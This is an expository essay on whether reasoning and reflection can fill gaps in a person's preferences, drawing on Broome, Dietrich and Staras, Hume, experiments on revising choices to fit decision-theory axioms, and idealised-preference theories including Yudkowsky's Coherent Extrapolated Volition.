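| Completeness | Everyone holds at least one of U | Preferring T to L, preferring L to T, or being indifferent | In ordinary cases, only by making some consistent people inconsistent |

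For any theory of rationality, some set of rules achieves all the theory's closedness requirements and never makes a consistent person inconsistent. The proof uses one rule for each requirement. Here, a person is consistent if she could become fully rational by adding attitudes without dropping any. The resulting set of attitudes would already satisfy every closedness requirement, so the rules never add anything outside it.

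Reasoning by these rules can't always satisfy consistency requirements, because the rules can't remove a preference. Someone who prefers T to L and also L to T has to drop one of the two. But the theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a person who starts out consistent can stay that way. Broome thinks automatic processes usually prevent contradictions. Dietrich and colleagues add that reasoning can help remove an attitude indirectly, for instance by undermining someone's grounds for it, after which it may fade.

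Completeness matters most for constructed preferences. A rule with no premises, such as "always come to prefer T to L", achieves it easily. But if the graduate already prefers L to T+ and T+ to T, the rule would give her circular preferences. Dietrich and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever each attitude that would satisfy completeness is falsifiable, meaning that adopting it would make at least one consistent person inconsistent. Preferences and indifference are falsifiable on any ordinary theory.

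The proof starts from a person with no attitudes. If the rules achieve completeness for everyone, they must give her some attitude towards the pair, say a preference for T over L. But the rules apply based only on attitudes that are present, so they will give the same preference to everyone who has more attitudes than she does. That includes everyone else, and some of them will hold attitudes that conflict with this preference.

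The graduate may still be able to close her gap by reasoning, because some of her many other attitudes may support a preference for one of the jobs. The theorem rules out a general method that gives every reasoner a complete ranking and never leads a consistent reasoner into contradiction. So the extension claim holds only to the extent that people's other attitudes give them something to reason from.

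It also casts doubt on completeness as a requirement of rationality. If nothing the graduate believes or prefers supports a conclusion about T and L, it seems odd to call her irrational for not reaching one. She can also avoid money pumps without reaching one. Dietrich and colleagues are sympathetic to this response but point out that something like completeness is hard to give up when people have to act. Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay, has complete preferences because it is indifferent between them, but it still needs to form an intention to eat one. They prove a similar negative result for requirements of that kind.

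Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, apply the result to people whose choices change with irrelevant features of the context. Behavioural economists often blame faulty reasoning. Another explanation is that such a person has no preference between the options and makes no mistake. Her reasoning doesn't settle the choice, so automatic processes do, and the context affects which option they select. This explanation fits the gambling experiments fairly well. But Dietrich, Staras and Sugden also describe people who would pay a small premium for whichever option they pick in each context, and someone with no preference has no obvious reason to pay. Perhaps she forms a preference on the spot and loses it when the context changes.

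### Choosing a conclusion

One way to fill the gap is to allow rules that start from the absence of an attitude. For example, a rule might take the graduate from having no preference between two jobs to preferring the more useful one. Dietrich and colleagues note that if reasoning could start from absences and also remove attitudes, it could achieve both completeness and consistency. Broome's account excludes such rules because nobody can bring an absence to mind. The graduate can think "I have no preference", but then she is reasoning from a belief about herself. These rules would also need justification, because a rule that favours teaching whenever the graduate is undecided is no better supported than one that favours law.

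Dietrich and Staras instead allow a person to choose between rival conclusions. In their example, adapted from Broome, someone intends to visit Venice and believes that she can get there only by boat or by train, which are equally good. She can reason to an intention to take the boat or to an intention to take the train. They represent this with a rule (P, K), where P is a set of premises and K is a set of possible conclusions. If she holds everything in P and nothing in K, she adds any one member of K. The rule then no longer applies, because she already has a conclusion.

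For the graduate, P might consist of her beliefs that teaching is more useful and law pays better, together with her concern for usefulness and pay, and K might be {T ≻ L, L ≻ T}. This makes the distinction between kinds of gap precise. Suppose she reasons until her rules yield nothing new. A gap is uniquely resolvable if every line of reasoning leads to the same preference, and multiply resolvable if different lines lead to different preferences. If none leads to a preference or to indifference, her rules can't resolve the gap.

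It also gives a formal version of the openness claim. Dietrich and Staras argue that when a person could have reached a different conclusion, her starting attitudes do not entail the one she reached. Someone who knew all the graduate's attitudes and every entailment between them could work out that she may come to prefer teaching, but not that she will.

She does need to apply transitivity before she chooses. If she prefers L to T+ and T+ to T but hasn't yet concluded that she prefers L to T, the rule will let her choose T ≻ L, which would make her preferences circular. Once she has drawn every conclusion that transitivity allows, she can safely choose either way where she still has no preference. A circle would need a chain of preferences leading back from one job to the other, and she would already have derived a preference from that chain.

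It is harder to explain why the traveller stops at one conclusion. Her premises support the train as well as they support the boat, and they are still there after she has settled on the boat. Dietrich and Staras offer several explanations:

- She may first form a broad intention to take a boat or a train, which she or some automatic process later narrows down.
- She may reason partly from the absence of either intention, and settling on the boat ends that absence.
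- She may start reasoning towards the train, remember that she already intends to take the boat, and stop because continuing would seem wrong to her.
- She may need an extra premise, the belief that she hasn't yet formed either intention. She gets it by introspection, and her own conclusion makes it false.

The explanation that relies on remembering is probably closest to Broome's view and seems the most natural. It also applies easily to preferences, since the graduate can remember on Saturday that she settled on teaching. The broad intention applies less easily. A person can intend to take either a boat or a train, but it is hard to see what a broad preference between teaching and law would be.

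A more basic difference between the two cases is that the traveller chooses only an intention. She can intend to take the boat and still think the train equally good. The graduate could also intend to teach without filling the gap in her preferences. Dietrich and Staras see no principled reason to limit choice to cases like the traveller's, which mix beliefs and intentions, but they admit that convincing examples involving a single type of attitude are harder to find.

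Whether people can choose their preferences also depends on what makes reasoning correct. For Broome, reasoning is correct if rationality permits a person to base the conclusion on the premises, and it might permit more than one conclusion. He hopes to derive these permissions from requirements of rationality. McHugh and Way (2015), in *Broome on Reasoning*, object that he can't, because people can satisfy a requirement by terrible reasoning, such as "I'm not going to do it, so it must be all right not to." McHugh and Way propose that correct reasoning leads, other things being equal, from correct attitudes to correct attitudes, and that the reasoner must be able to be sensitive to this.

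McHugh and Way suggest that it is correct to intend to do something when you are permitted to do it and it is up to you, so the traveller can correctly intend to take either the boat or the train. But they assume that it is correct to prefer one thing to another only if it is better. If neither career is better, the graduate can't correctly conclude her reasoning with a preference for teaching.

Someone who believes in multiply resolvable gaps could say instead that a preference is correct if it is permissible. The graduate may permissibly come to prefer T to L, or L to T+. But if she did both, transitivity would lead her to prefer T to T+, which is not permissible, since T is the same job with less pay. So her preferences must be permissible together as well as individually, as they would be if a single weight between 0.4 and 0.7 supported them all.

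### Hume's objection

David Hume would have said that reasoning can produce a preference only if a desire or preference is among its starting points. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he argued that reason discovers facts and relations between ideas, while passions supply the ends. He thought it was not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

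Much of Broome's model is compatible with this. The cyclist starts with two preferences and ends with three, and the graduate can't use the transitivity rule to form a preference about the law job until she already has one that involves it. But Broome also thinks people can reason from the belief that they ought to do something to the intention to do it. If so, perhaps the graduate could reason from the belief that teaching is better to a preference for teaching. Followers of Hume would reply that the belief moves her only because she already wants to do what is best.

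Some philosophers reply that people can reason about ends that are too vague to act on. Bernard Williams gave the example of someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would be entertaining. A concert or a card game would be the entertainment itself rather than a means to it. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that much practical reasoning is of this kind.

The graduate wants her work to be useful, but she has never asked whether she cares more about how much good she does or about helping people she gets to know. She remembers enjoying a summer of tutoring and feeling flat after raising a large sum for a hospital she never saw. She concludes that she wants to know the people she helps, which favours teaching. She started with an end, as Hume requires, but she had to make it more specific before she could reason from it to a preference between the jobs.

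A Humean can say that the memories showed her what she had wanted all along, or that they gave her a new desire, which reason did not produce. This is a good reply if only one way of specifying her end fits the rest of what she cares about. If several fit, she had no specific want to discover, and the memories still count as reasons for the specification she adopted. Her reasoning ruled out some specifications, such as work that is useful only to her employer, and gave her some support for another, though it need not have compelled her to adopt it. Hume seems right that she couldn't have started from nothing, but her conclusion can still go beyond what she started with.

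Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a different account of how reasons lead to preferences. In their model, as Dietrich and colleagues summarise it, a person sees each option as a bundle of the properties that currently motivate her, and prefers the option whose bundle she ranks higher. Her ranking of bundles stays the same across contexts, but the properties that motivate her can change.

Suppose that on Monday the graduate thinks only about usefulness and pay, and has no ranking between a useful job and a well-paid one. During the week she notices that teachers get home early. She already ranks a job that is useful and gets her home early above one that is well paid, so she now prefers teaching. She formed this preference by considering another reason, without changing her ranking of bundles.

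But this doesn't fully answer Hume, since the model takes the ranking of bundles as given and a Humean can say that the ranking comes from the passions. The model also doesn't establish openness. If the ranking is complete, it already fixes which job the graduate would prefer after considering every property that matters to her. If it has gaps, she may consider all those properties and still be undecided.

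*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) models how this kind of deliberation should show up in a person's choices. In the model, options differ on two fixed dimensions, and deliberation gives more emphasis to one of them. If a person reverses a choice between two options after deliberating, she must switch to the one that is better on the emphasised dimension. As the emphasis grows, each further switch within the same set of options takes her to one that is better on that dimension and worse on the other, and she never returns to an option she has abandoned.

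For example, if the graduate gives more and more weight to meaning, she might move from the law firm to the legal charity and then to teaching. If she went back to the law firm, something other than a growing emphasis on meaning would have to explain it. The test doesn't assume exact weights, but Ertemel models a change from one ranking to another, not how someone forms a preference where she had none. A graduate could also pass the test because a recruiter for the school kept telling her how meaningful teaching is. Her choices would follow the same path whether she had weighed what he said or had only heard it often.

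## What people do when shown that their choices conflict

The theorems about reasoning concern what people could achieve by applying rules to their preferences. Only experiments can show whether reflection actually makes people's preferences more orderly. Experimenters usually let people make choices that break an axiom of decision theory, point out the conflict and give them a chance to change their minds.

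### The Allais choices

The best-known conflict of this kind dates from 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put hypothetical choices to economists in Paris. In a common version, a person will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. She chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
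| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, which guarantees a million dollars, and D, which offers a much larger prize than C with almost the same chance of winning. Choosing both breaks independence, the axiom about mixing two gambles with the same third one. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so only the other eleven tickets should affect either choice. On those eleven, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

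No utility function for money can remove the conflict. For someone who maximises expected utility, preferring A to B means that

0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0),

and preferring D to C means exactly the reverse.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory included a version of independence, also chose A and D. After looking at the choices laid out by ticket, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He could also have satisfied independence by keeping D and switching from A to B. Allais thought that A and D were a reasonable pair. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, whereas nobody who takes D gives up a certainty.

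### Two early experiments

In 1968 MacCrimmon tested whether other people would react as Savage had. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes how he had business executives make choices, read arguments for and against five postulates of decision theory, and then discuss them with him for about half an hour. Most of the executives' choices fitted the postulates either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he might have unintentionally steered the executives.

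In 1974, Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation. Their 29 participants answered a version of the Allais problem. Those who had violated independence then read Savage's argument for respecting it, and those who had respected it read Allais's argument for violating it. Few changed their choices, and violating independence remained the most common pattern.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had people read both arguments before choosing. People rated the argument against independence as more convincing, yet most then made choices in the Allais problem that satisfied the axiom. So people may not follow the principle they find more persuasive, which makes it risky to infer their principles from their choices.

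### Paying people to pick their axioms

In both early studies, people first saw the axiom when the experimenter argued for or against it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead began by finding out which axioms people wanted to follow. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates.

Participants first saw a series of rules drawn as pictures, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they could let the experimenters apply it to a choice on their behalf or make that choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose blue over orange and orange over green would get blue instead of green. Any of these decisions could determine a participant's payment, so participants did best by selecting only rules they agreed with. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included "control axioms", which reversed the conclusion of each real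 axiom. The control for transitivity would give the same person green. On average, about 85% of people selected each real axiom and about 10% selected each control.

Next, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce as many violations as possible. People who had selected an axiom to follow broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it. Three-quarters of the people who had selected independence broke it at least once.

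Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The table shows what they did in 468 conflicts with real axioms and, in the last column, in 124 conflicts with the control axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed choices to fit it | Dropped it | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
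|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity | Someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Consistency | Someone who picks A over B once does so every time | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share with another shared part does not change the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
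| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change the choice | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Dominance | If one lottery gives a better chance of beating any given amount, it is the one to pick | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |
| All | | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both or changed their choices in a way that still left a conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a decision as a mistake if the person changes it to remove a conflict. When people removed a conflict with a standard axiom, they changed their lottery choices 79% of the time and dropped the axiom the rest of the time. With the control axioms, they changed their choices only 36% of the time. People who removed a conflict therefore usually kept the standard axiom, but they did not favour just any rule.

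More than a third of the conflicts remained, and fatigue may explain some of them. In a version where people paid $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts in place at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, which tested only independence. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time. When their choices conflicted with the opposite rule, they changed them to fit that rule at the same rate. The revisions towards independence are therefore weak evidence that people accept the axiom.

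### Which axioms people revise towards

The overall figures combine axioms with very different results. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, without giving more weight to people with many conflicts. They confirmed that people selected every real axiom more often than its opposite. But people revised their choices towards the real axiom reliably more often than towards its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, not for independence, dominance, branch independence or consistency.

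This does not mean that people were content to break those four axioms. For example, they fixed most of their violations of consistency, but the comparison between consistency and its opposite is based on only seven conflicts. The result for independence is more informative because the larger online experiment found the same thing.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people that tested only the irrelevant-alternatives axiom. On average, people revised 21% of their violations to fit the axiom and 7% to fit its opposite. The difference was reliable but smaller than in the laboratory, where the same measure gave about 71% and 17%. Just over half of the online participants also selected the rule opposite to the axiom, compared with 12% in the laboratory, so many may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

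Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people revise towards transitivity but not independence. The first is that independence, dominance and branch independence are harder to apply because they involve mixtures of lotteries. People may endorse such a rule and still not see how their choices break it, even when it is explained to them. The second reason is that people reject independence. People who reject it have reflected on the conflict and agree with Allais, whereas people who can't follow the explanation have not yet reflected on the conflict.

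In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with real payments, and as Bayle and colleagues note, violations of independence again persisted despite the argument against them. Of the 147 participants, 60 violated independence before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards, though many individuals switched. Among the 60 who had violated independence and then read Savage's argument, 32 switched to respecting it. Among the 87 who had respected it and then read Allais's argument, 31 switched to the pattern he defended. Violations were about equally common in both directions before the arguments, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Reflection made these people's choices more systematic but did not bring them closer to expected utility theory.

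Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. The axioms may have looked especially sensible next to the control axioms, which were their opposites, and nothing in the experiment brought out reasons for breaking them. Herweg and colleagues left out the control axioms and lined up the lotteries' payoffs so that people could see what they might regret. In one problem, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but one also offered a 42% chance of €9 and the other a 38% chance. Dominance favours the lottery with the 42% chance, but for a fifth of the numbers the computer could draw, that lottery paid nothing while the other paid €30.

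People selected the axioms less often in this version, with rates ranging from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. All 237 participants could then revise everything, including choices that violated no axiom. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up neither endorsing nor obeying it. About 70% of the violations in these two categories were intentional.

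Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck arises because Herweg and colleagues also count people who rejected an axiom from the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only conflicts with axioms that people had selected. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of violations classed as intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom (for transitivity, from 73% to 43%). Their broader count is fairer to people who reject the axioms, but "intentional" may be too strong for some of these violations. Someone with a gap in her preferences between two lotteries might decline a rule that would choose for her and see nothing to correct, even if she has no preference that contradicts the rule.

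### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without stating any axioms as general rules. Students saw the same choice in several forms. For instance, one form showed an investment as two coin tosses in a row, and another listed the overall chance of each outcome. Under most of the axioms in the study, the form should make no difference to what a student chooses.

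A student who had answered two forms differently then saw both answers on one screen and said whether it made sense for them to differ. If she thought they should be the same, she could choose which answer to keep, or change her mind and leave both as they were. When her choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, she could rank the options or decline to. The 237 students who returned a few weeks later repeated the whole procedure.

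Among those 237 students, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second, and circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Some of the inconsistency returned between sessions, but students still had fewer inconsistencies at the start of the second session than at the start of the first, even when the sums of money were different.

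One exception was the axiom that someone who has reached a certain point in an investment plan should choose the same way whether or not she gave up a safe option to get there. Students broke it about 14% of the time both before reconsidering and at the end, so they were evidently willing to keep some differences between their choices.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for pairs that conflicted, so being asked to think again had little effect by itself. But when answers conflicted, students also read that they had chosen different options in the two questions, and some may have taken this as a hint to change an answer.

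The students' raw choices drifted slightly towards riskier investments, but when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a statistical model, they found no systematic change in average risk aversion. The variance of what the model treats as random error fell by about 70%. They attribute the drift to this fall, because the students were highly tolerant of risk in the model and so their errors had mostly made them look too cautious. The model assumes that each student has a definite level of risk aversion at every stage, so it would also count an unsettled trade-off between risk and money as error.

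When the students revised an inconsistency, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. When they declined to rank options that their choices had ranked in a circle, their most common reason, at 46%, was that they didn't know which they preferred. They said the options were equally good only 15% of the time. People can't always explain their choices reliably, but these answers suggest that some of the conflicts came from gaps in the students' preferences.

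### Discussion without a conflict

Reflection seems to change people's preferences much less when nobody points out a conflict. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2006), fifteen people with an average age of 64 met five times to value 41 descriptions of ill health, from eczema to heart failure. They used the standard gamble, which measures how bad a condition is by the risk of death a person would accept for a chance of full health, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

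Each person first gave her values alone. The group then saw and discussed everyone's answers, and each person could revise her own. Seven people made revisions, changing only 16 of the 441 values (3.6%). One value moved by 0.45, but the group's average for a condition typically moved by about 0.005. Members still found the discussion useful, partly because it reassured them about their answers.

Stein and colleagues also describe two studies by Shiell and co-workers. In one, 42 people valued two health states repeatedly. Most gave stable answers, but a third changed theirs and suggested that the interviews had made them think more deeply about their values. In the other, some participants took home a booklet that explained what their answers implied and asked whether those answers still reflected their values. The booklet had no detectable effect.

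Most of these people may not have started with finished preferences. Members of Stein's group knew they would have to explain their numbers to the others, and some said this made people take more care. They may have done most of their reasoning before they wrote anything down. Even someone who had just made up a value would have had little reason to abandon it minutes later, when nothing she heard conflicted with it. A stable answer may have started out arbitrary, as with the prices people set for listening to unpleasant noises.

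### Slips, new preferences and compliance

Suppose the graduate picks teaching (T) over law (L) on Monday and law over teaching with the raise (T+) on Wednesday. She also prefers T+ to T, so her choices form a cycle. On Friday her friend points this out, and she changes Wednesday's choice to T+. There are three ways to interpret this change.

- She corrected a slip. She preferred teaching all along and misapplied that preference on Wednesday.
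- She formed a preference. She had a gap between law and both teaching jobs, and settled the trade-off only when she saw her choices side by side.
- She complied. She still has no view about teaching and law, but her friend had shown her a rule and she didn't want to look confused.

Her choices end up equally consistent under each reading, so we can't tell which is right from a fall in inconsistency. Some economists hope to recover people's real preferences by removing their errors, but this works only if most revisions correct mistakes.

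Some revisions probably just correct careless choices. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's tests of transitivity, one lottery clearly had a higher average payoff and a lower risk of a poor result than the others. Anyone whose choices formed a circle there was probably not paying attention. This helps explain why people were so ready to correct their violations of transitivity, but it also means we can learn little from the result about hard choices such as the graduate's.

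Compliance can't explain everything, since few people in the laboratory selected the control axioms and many left conflicts alone. It may explain much of the revision towards independence online, where the opposite rule did just as well. There, people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped it 17% of the time. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If revising towards independence came mainly from careful thought, the higher scorers should have been the ones who favoured it.

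The evidence that people formed new preferences is suggestive but indirect. Some of it comes from the students who said that the questions had changed what they wanted. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and had switched them all to what the rule would pick. Someone who had a gap in their preferences and used the rule to fill it might behave this way. Humphrey and Kruse's results are also hard to explain by slips alone, because arguments for opposite conclusions each persuaded at least a large minority of their readers.

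Researchers would learn most from observing which choice people change to resolve a conflict. The graduate could also have broken her circle by changing Monday's choice to law. An experimenter could ask people about the same pairs several times before mentioning any conflict, and let them answer that they don't know. The experimenter could then point out the conflict and randomly assign half of them to think first about usefulness and the other half about pay. Some weeks later, everyone would choose between new jobs that involved the same trade-off, with no mention of a rule.

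If people were correcting slips, their earlier answers should predict which choice they change, and both groups should end up favouring teaching equally often. If they were forming preferences where their values had left the choice open, many should first say that they don't know. The two groups should then settle on different jobs more often than chance would explain, and still differ weeks later. If they were only complying, they should revise their choices just as readily to fit an opposite rule, and their choices should become inconsistent again once nobody mentions a rule. A uniquely resolvable gap would be the hardest case to identify, because both groups would reach the same answer, as they would after correcting a slip. Only the earlier "I don't know" would distinguish the gap from a slip.

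Benjamin and colleagues ran one part of such a test when they invited students back for a second session. Students' first answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%, so students were not just resolving the conflicts at random. But every student reconsidered in the same kind of way, and nobody knows whether students led to think first about poverty in old age would have settled on safer investments than students who thought first about what they could do with the money.

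## Whether ideal reflection would settle what a person prefers

The people in these experiments reflected briefly, on conflicts an experimenter chose for them. With more time and better information, they might have settled everything they left open. Several philosophers have defined what a person really wants, or what is good for her, as what she would want after ideal reflection. If such reflection could end in only one ranking, the graduate's gap between teaching and law would be uniquely resolvable, and the openness claim would be false.

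### Idealised preferences

An idealised preference is what a person would prefer after reflecting under specified good conditions, such as full information. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that one thing is better for a person than another if she prefers it for its own sake while fully acquainted with both.

Later philosophers specified the conditions in different ways. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. This wording avoids implying that a person has no use for information her ideal version already has. A graduate who knew everything would have no use for a conversation with a practising lawyer, but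 she might well want her actual self to have one. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that what matters is what people would want to want if they could fully imagine the options.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea from one person to humanity. He wanted to give a superintelligent AI a goal that did not depend on its programmers' moral views. Under his proposal, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

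In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. We can easily say that Fred really wants box B, because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would otherwise be just like the real one. Harder questions require a longer extrapolation, and Yudkowsky describes three ways in which it can become unreliable:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
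- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the present Fred.

Under the rules Yudkowsky first suggested, all three count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

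Yudkowsky thought that reflection from different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, or that the results might all converge. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, he wanted the AI to leave the options open. A later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes the task as superposing "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A person reaches a reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her general principles and her judgements about particular cases to each other until they fit together.

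### Why idealise at all

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that people's attitudes determine what is good for them should look to improved attitudes instead of actual ones. He pointed out that we replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a good battery keeps the watch accurate. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a dying battery, and we would have no reason to replace it. Similarly, if the graduate's attitudes make one job better for her, it is hard to see how they could need repair. Enoch concluded that idealisers can best explain why they look to improved attitudes by supposing that value is independent of us, as the time is independent of the watch, but they want to deny that value is independent of us.

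Sobel replies that idealisation does track something independent, namely what the options are like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers vary the order of the flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each and have her cleanse her palate. They don't need a view on which flavour she ought to like, and could run the test double-blind. Similarly, suppose the graduate wants the law job because she pictures herself arguing in court, but junior lawyers at the firm mostly check contracts. She wants the job as she falsely imagines it. Informed desires are, in Sobel's phrase, "more genuinely for their object".

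Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already allowed that someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value could idealise without facing the objection, and Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories as proposals of that kind.

Sobel's reply seems right about information, but it justifies less than many idealisers want. The organisers of the ice cream test vary the order because toothpaste can spoil the first flavour, and there is a fact about how that flavour tastes without toothpaste. But when the graduate weighs usefulness against pay, a subjectivist can't say that one order of reflection spoils the result unless the graduate already has correct weights for it to spoil.

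### An argument against a single end point

This suggests an argument with four premises.

1. There are several acceptable ways to idealise a person.
2. Some of them would end in different rankings.
3. Nothing in her present values selects one of them.
4. Nothing outside her values selects one either.

If all four are true, there is no single ranking that the graduate would reach by ideal reflection, because she would reach different rankings under different acceptable idealisations.

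Sobel's account rules out any way of idealising the graduate that gives her a false picture of the jobs. The ideal graduate knows exactly what it is like to teach a restless class on a wet afternoon and to check a contract at eight in the evening, but she still has to weigh one against the other. She could do so calmly or in the mood the classroom puts her in, and alone or in discussion with friends. If one desire conflicts with two others, she could drop it or live with the conflict. She also has to stop at some point, and if she stops after a thousand years, one can ask why she didn't take two thousand. Facts about the jobs don't settle these questions. Some procedures, such as brainwashing, are plainly unacceptable, but many others remain, so the first premise is fairly safe.

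### When the order of reflection matters

The graduate's case illustrates the claim that acceptable idealisations diverge. Considered separately, her dull summer job suggested a weight on meaning of at least 0.6, and her student debts suggested a weight of at most 0.5. If she were fully informed, she would consider both and have to reconcile these conclusions.

| How she reconciles them | Weight on meaning | Which job she prefers |
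|---|---|---|
| Starts with the dull job and keeps her first conclusion unless something refutes it | 0.6 to 0.7 | Teaching |
| Starts with the debts and keeps her first conclusion unless something refutes it | 0.4 to 0.5 | Law |
| Splits the difference between the two limits | 0.55 | Law, by 6.25 to 6.20 |
| Allows any weight between the two limits | 0.5 to 0.6 | Neither |

She has the same information in every row, and the first two rows differ only in what she thought about first. Philosophers call this path dependence.

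One could object that an ideal reasoner would consider both memories together, so their order would not matter. That would rule out the first two rows, but she would still have to choose between splitting the difference and leaving the range open. If she split it, she could also give one memory slightly more weight, and a little extra weight on the dull job would tip the result to teaching.

In other cases an ideal reasoner can't avoid the effects of the order in which she experiences her options. Although Sobel thinks informed-desire theories are the best accounts of well-being we have, he had earlier raised a problem for them about first kisses. To compare all the first kisses she might have, a person would need to know what each would be like, but after a few she can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. The ideal graduate likewise can't learn what it is like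 to start teaching at twenty-two, with no other career behind her, if she has just lived through forty years of law. She could forget each career before trying the next, but she would have to remember them all to compare them.

Experiments provide only indirect evidence on this point, because nobody can carry out ideal reflection. In Hoch's experiment, the order in which people thought of reasons affected their predictions only for a while, and longer reflection might remove other effects of order too. But the view that reflection has a single end point requires it to converge for every pair of options, so it is false if there are some pairs for which reflection does not converge. It seems more likely than not that such pairs exist among hard choices like the graduate's.

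The divergence would also be limited. In every row of the table, both of the graduate's jobs rank above one that is as dull as L and pays as badly as T. We could say that she has an idealised preference for one option over another if she would prefer it under every acceptable idealisation. The resulting ranking has the same form as one based on a set of utility functions, with gaps wherever the idealisations rank two options differently. Yudkowsky proposed something close to this for humanity.

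### Letting the person choose how to be idealised

The graduate may have views about how she ought to reflect. Perhaps she trusts what she thinks on a quiet morning more than what she thinks after an argument. Yudkowsky relies on such views when he says the AI should extrapolate people's wishes as they would want them extrapolated. If her views about reflection are definite enough, they determine a single idealisation, and the third premise is false.

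Her preferences about how to reflect may not be definite. She may also trust what she feels in front of a class, and have no view about which to trust when the two disagree. It is also not obvious why a preference about how to reflect should have authority over a preference about jobs. Sobel mentions Michael Smith's similar objection that followers of Hume have no reason to favour desires about desires over whichever desire is stronger. She could also be wrong about how to reflect. If she learned that quiet mornings would eventually make her indifferent to her family, she might reasonably stop trusting what she thinks on those mornings.

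It would be circular to resolve this last difficulty by using the procedure she would choose if she were better informed and more thoughtful, because we would first need to know which procedure makes her more thoughtful in the right way. Requiring only that a procedure lead to a self who approves of it is too weak, since procedures that lead to different preferences can all meet that requirement. Suppose the law firm runs a month-long course that turns almost everyone into an enthusiastic lawyer. The graduate will approve of the course if she completes it, because it led her to law, but if she spends the month in a school instead, she may approve of that month because it led her to teaching.

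Yudkowsky accepted that programmers would have to supply the first procedure, which could then work out what procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that one. He hoped that a merely satisfactory first procedure would be enough. It would be enough if all satisfactory first procedures led to the same result, but he left open whether they do.

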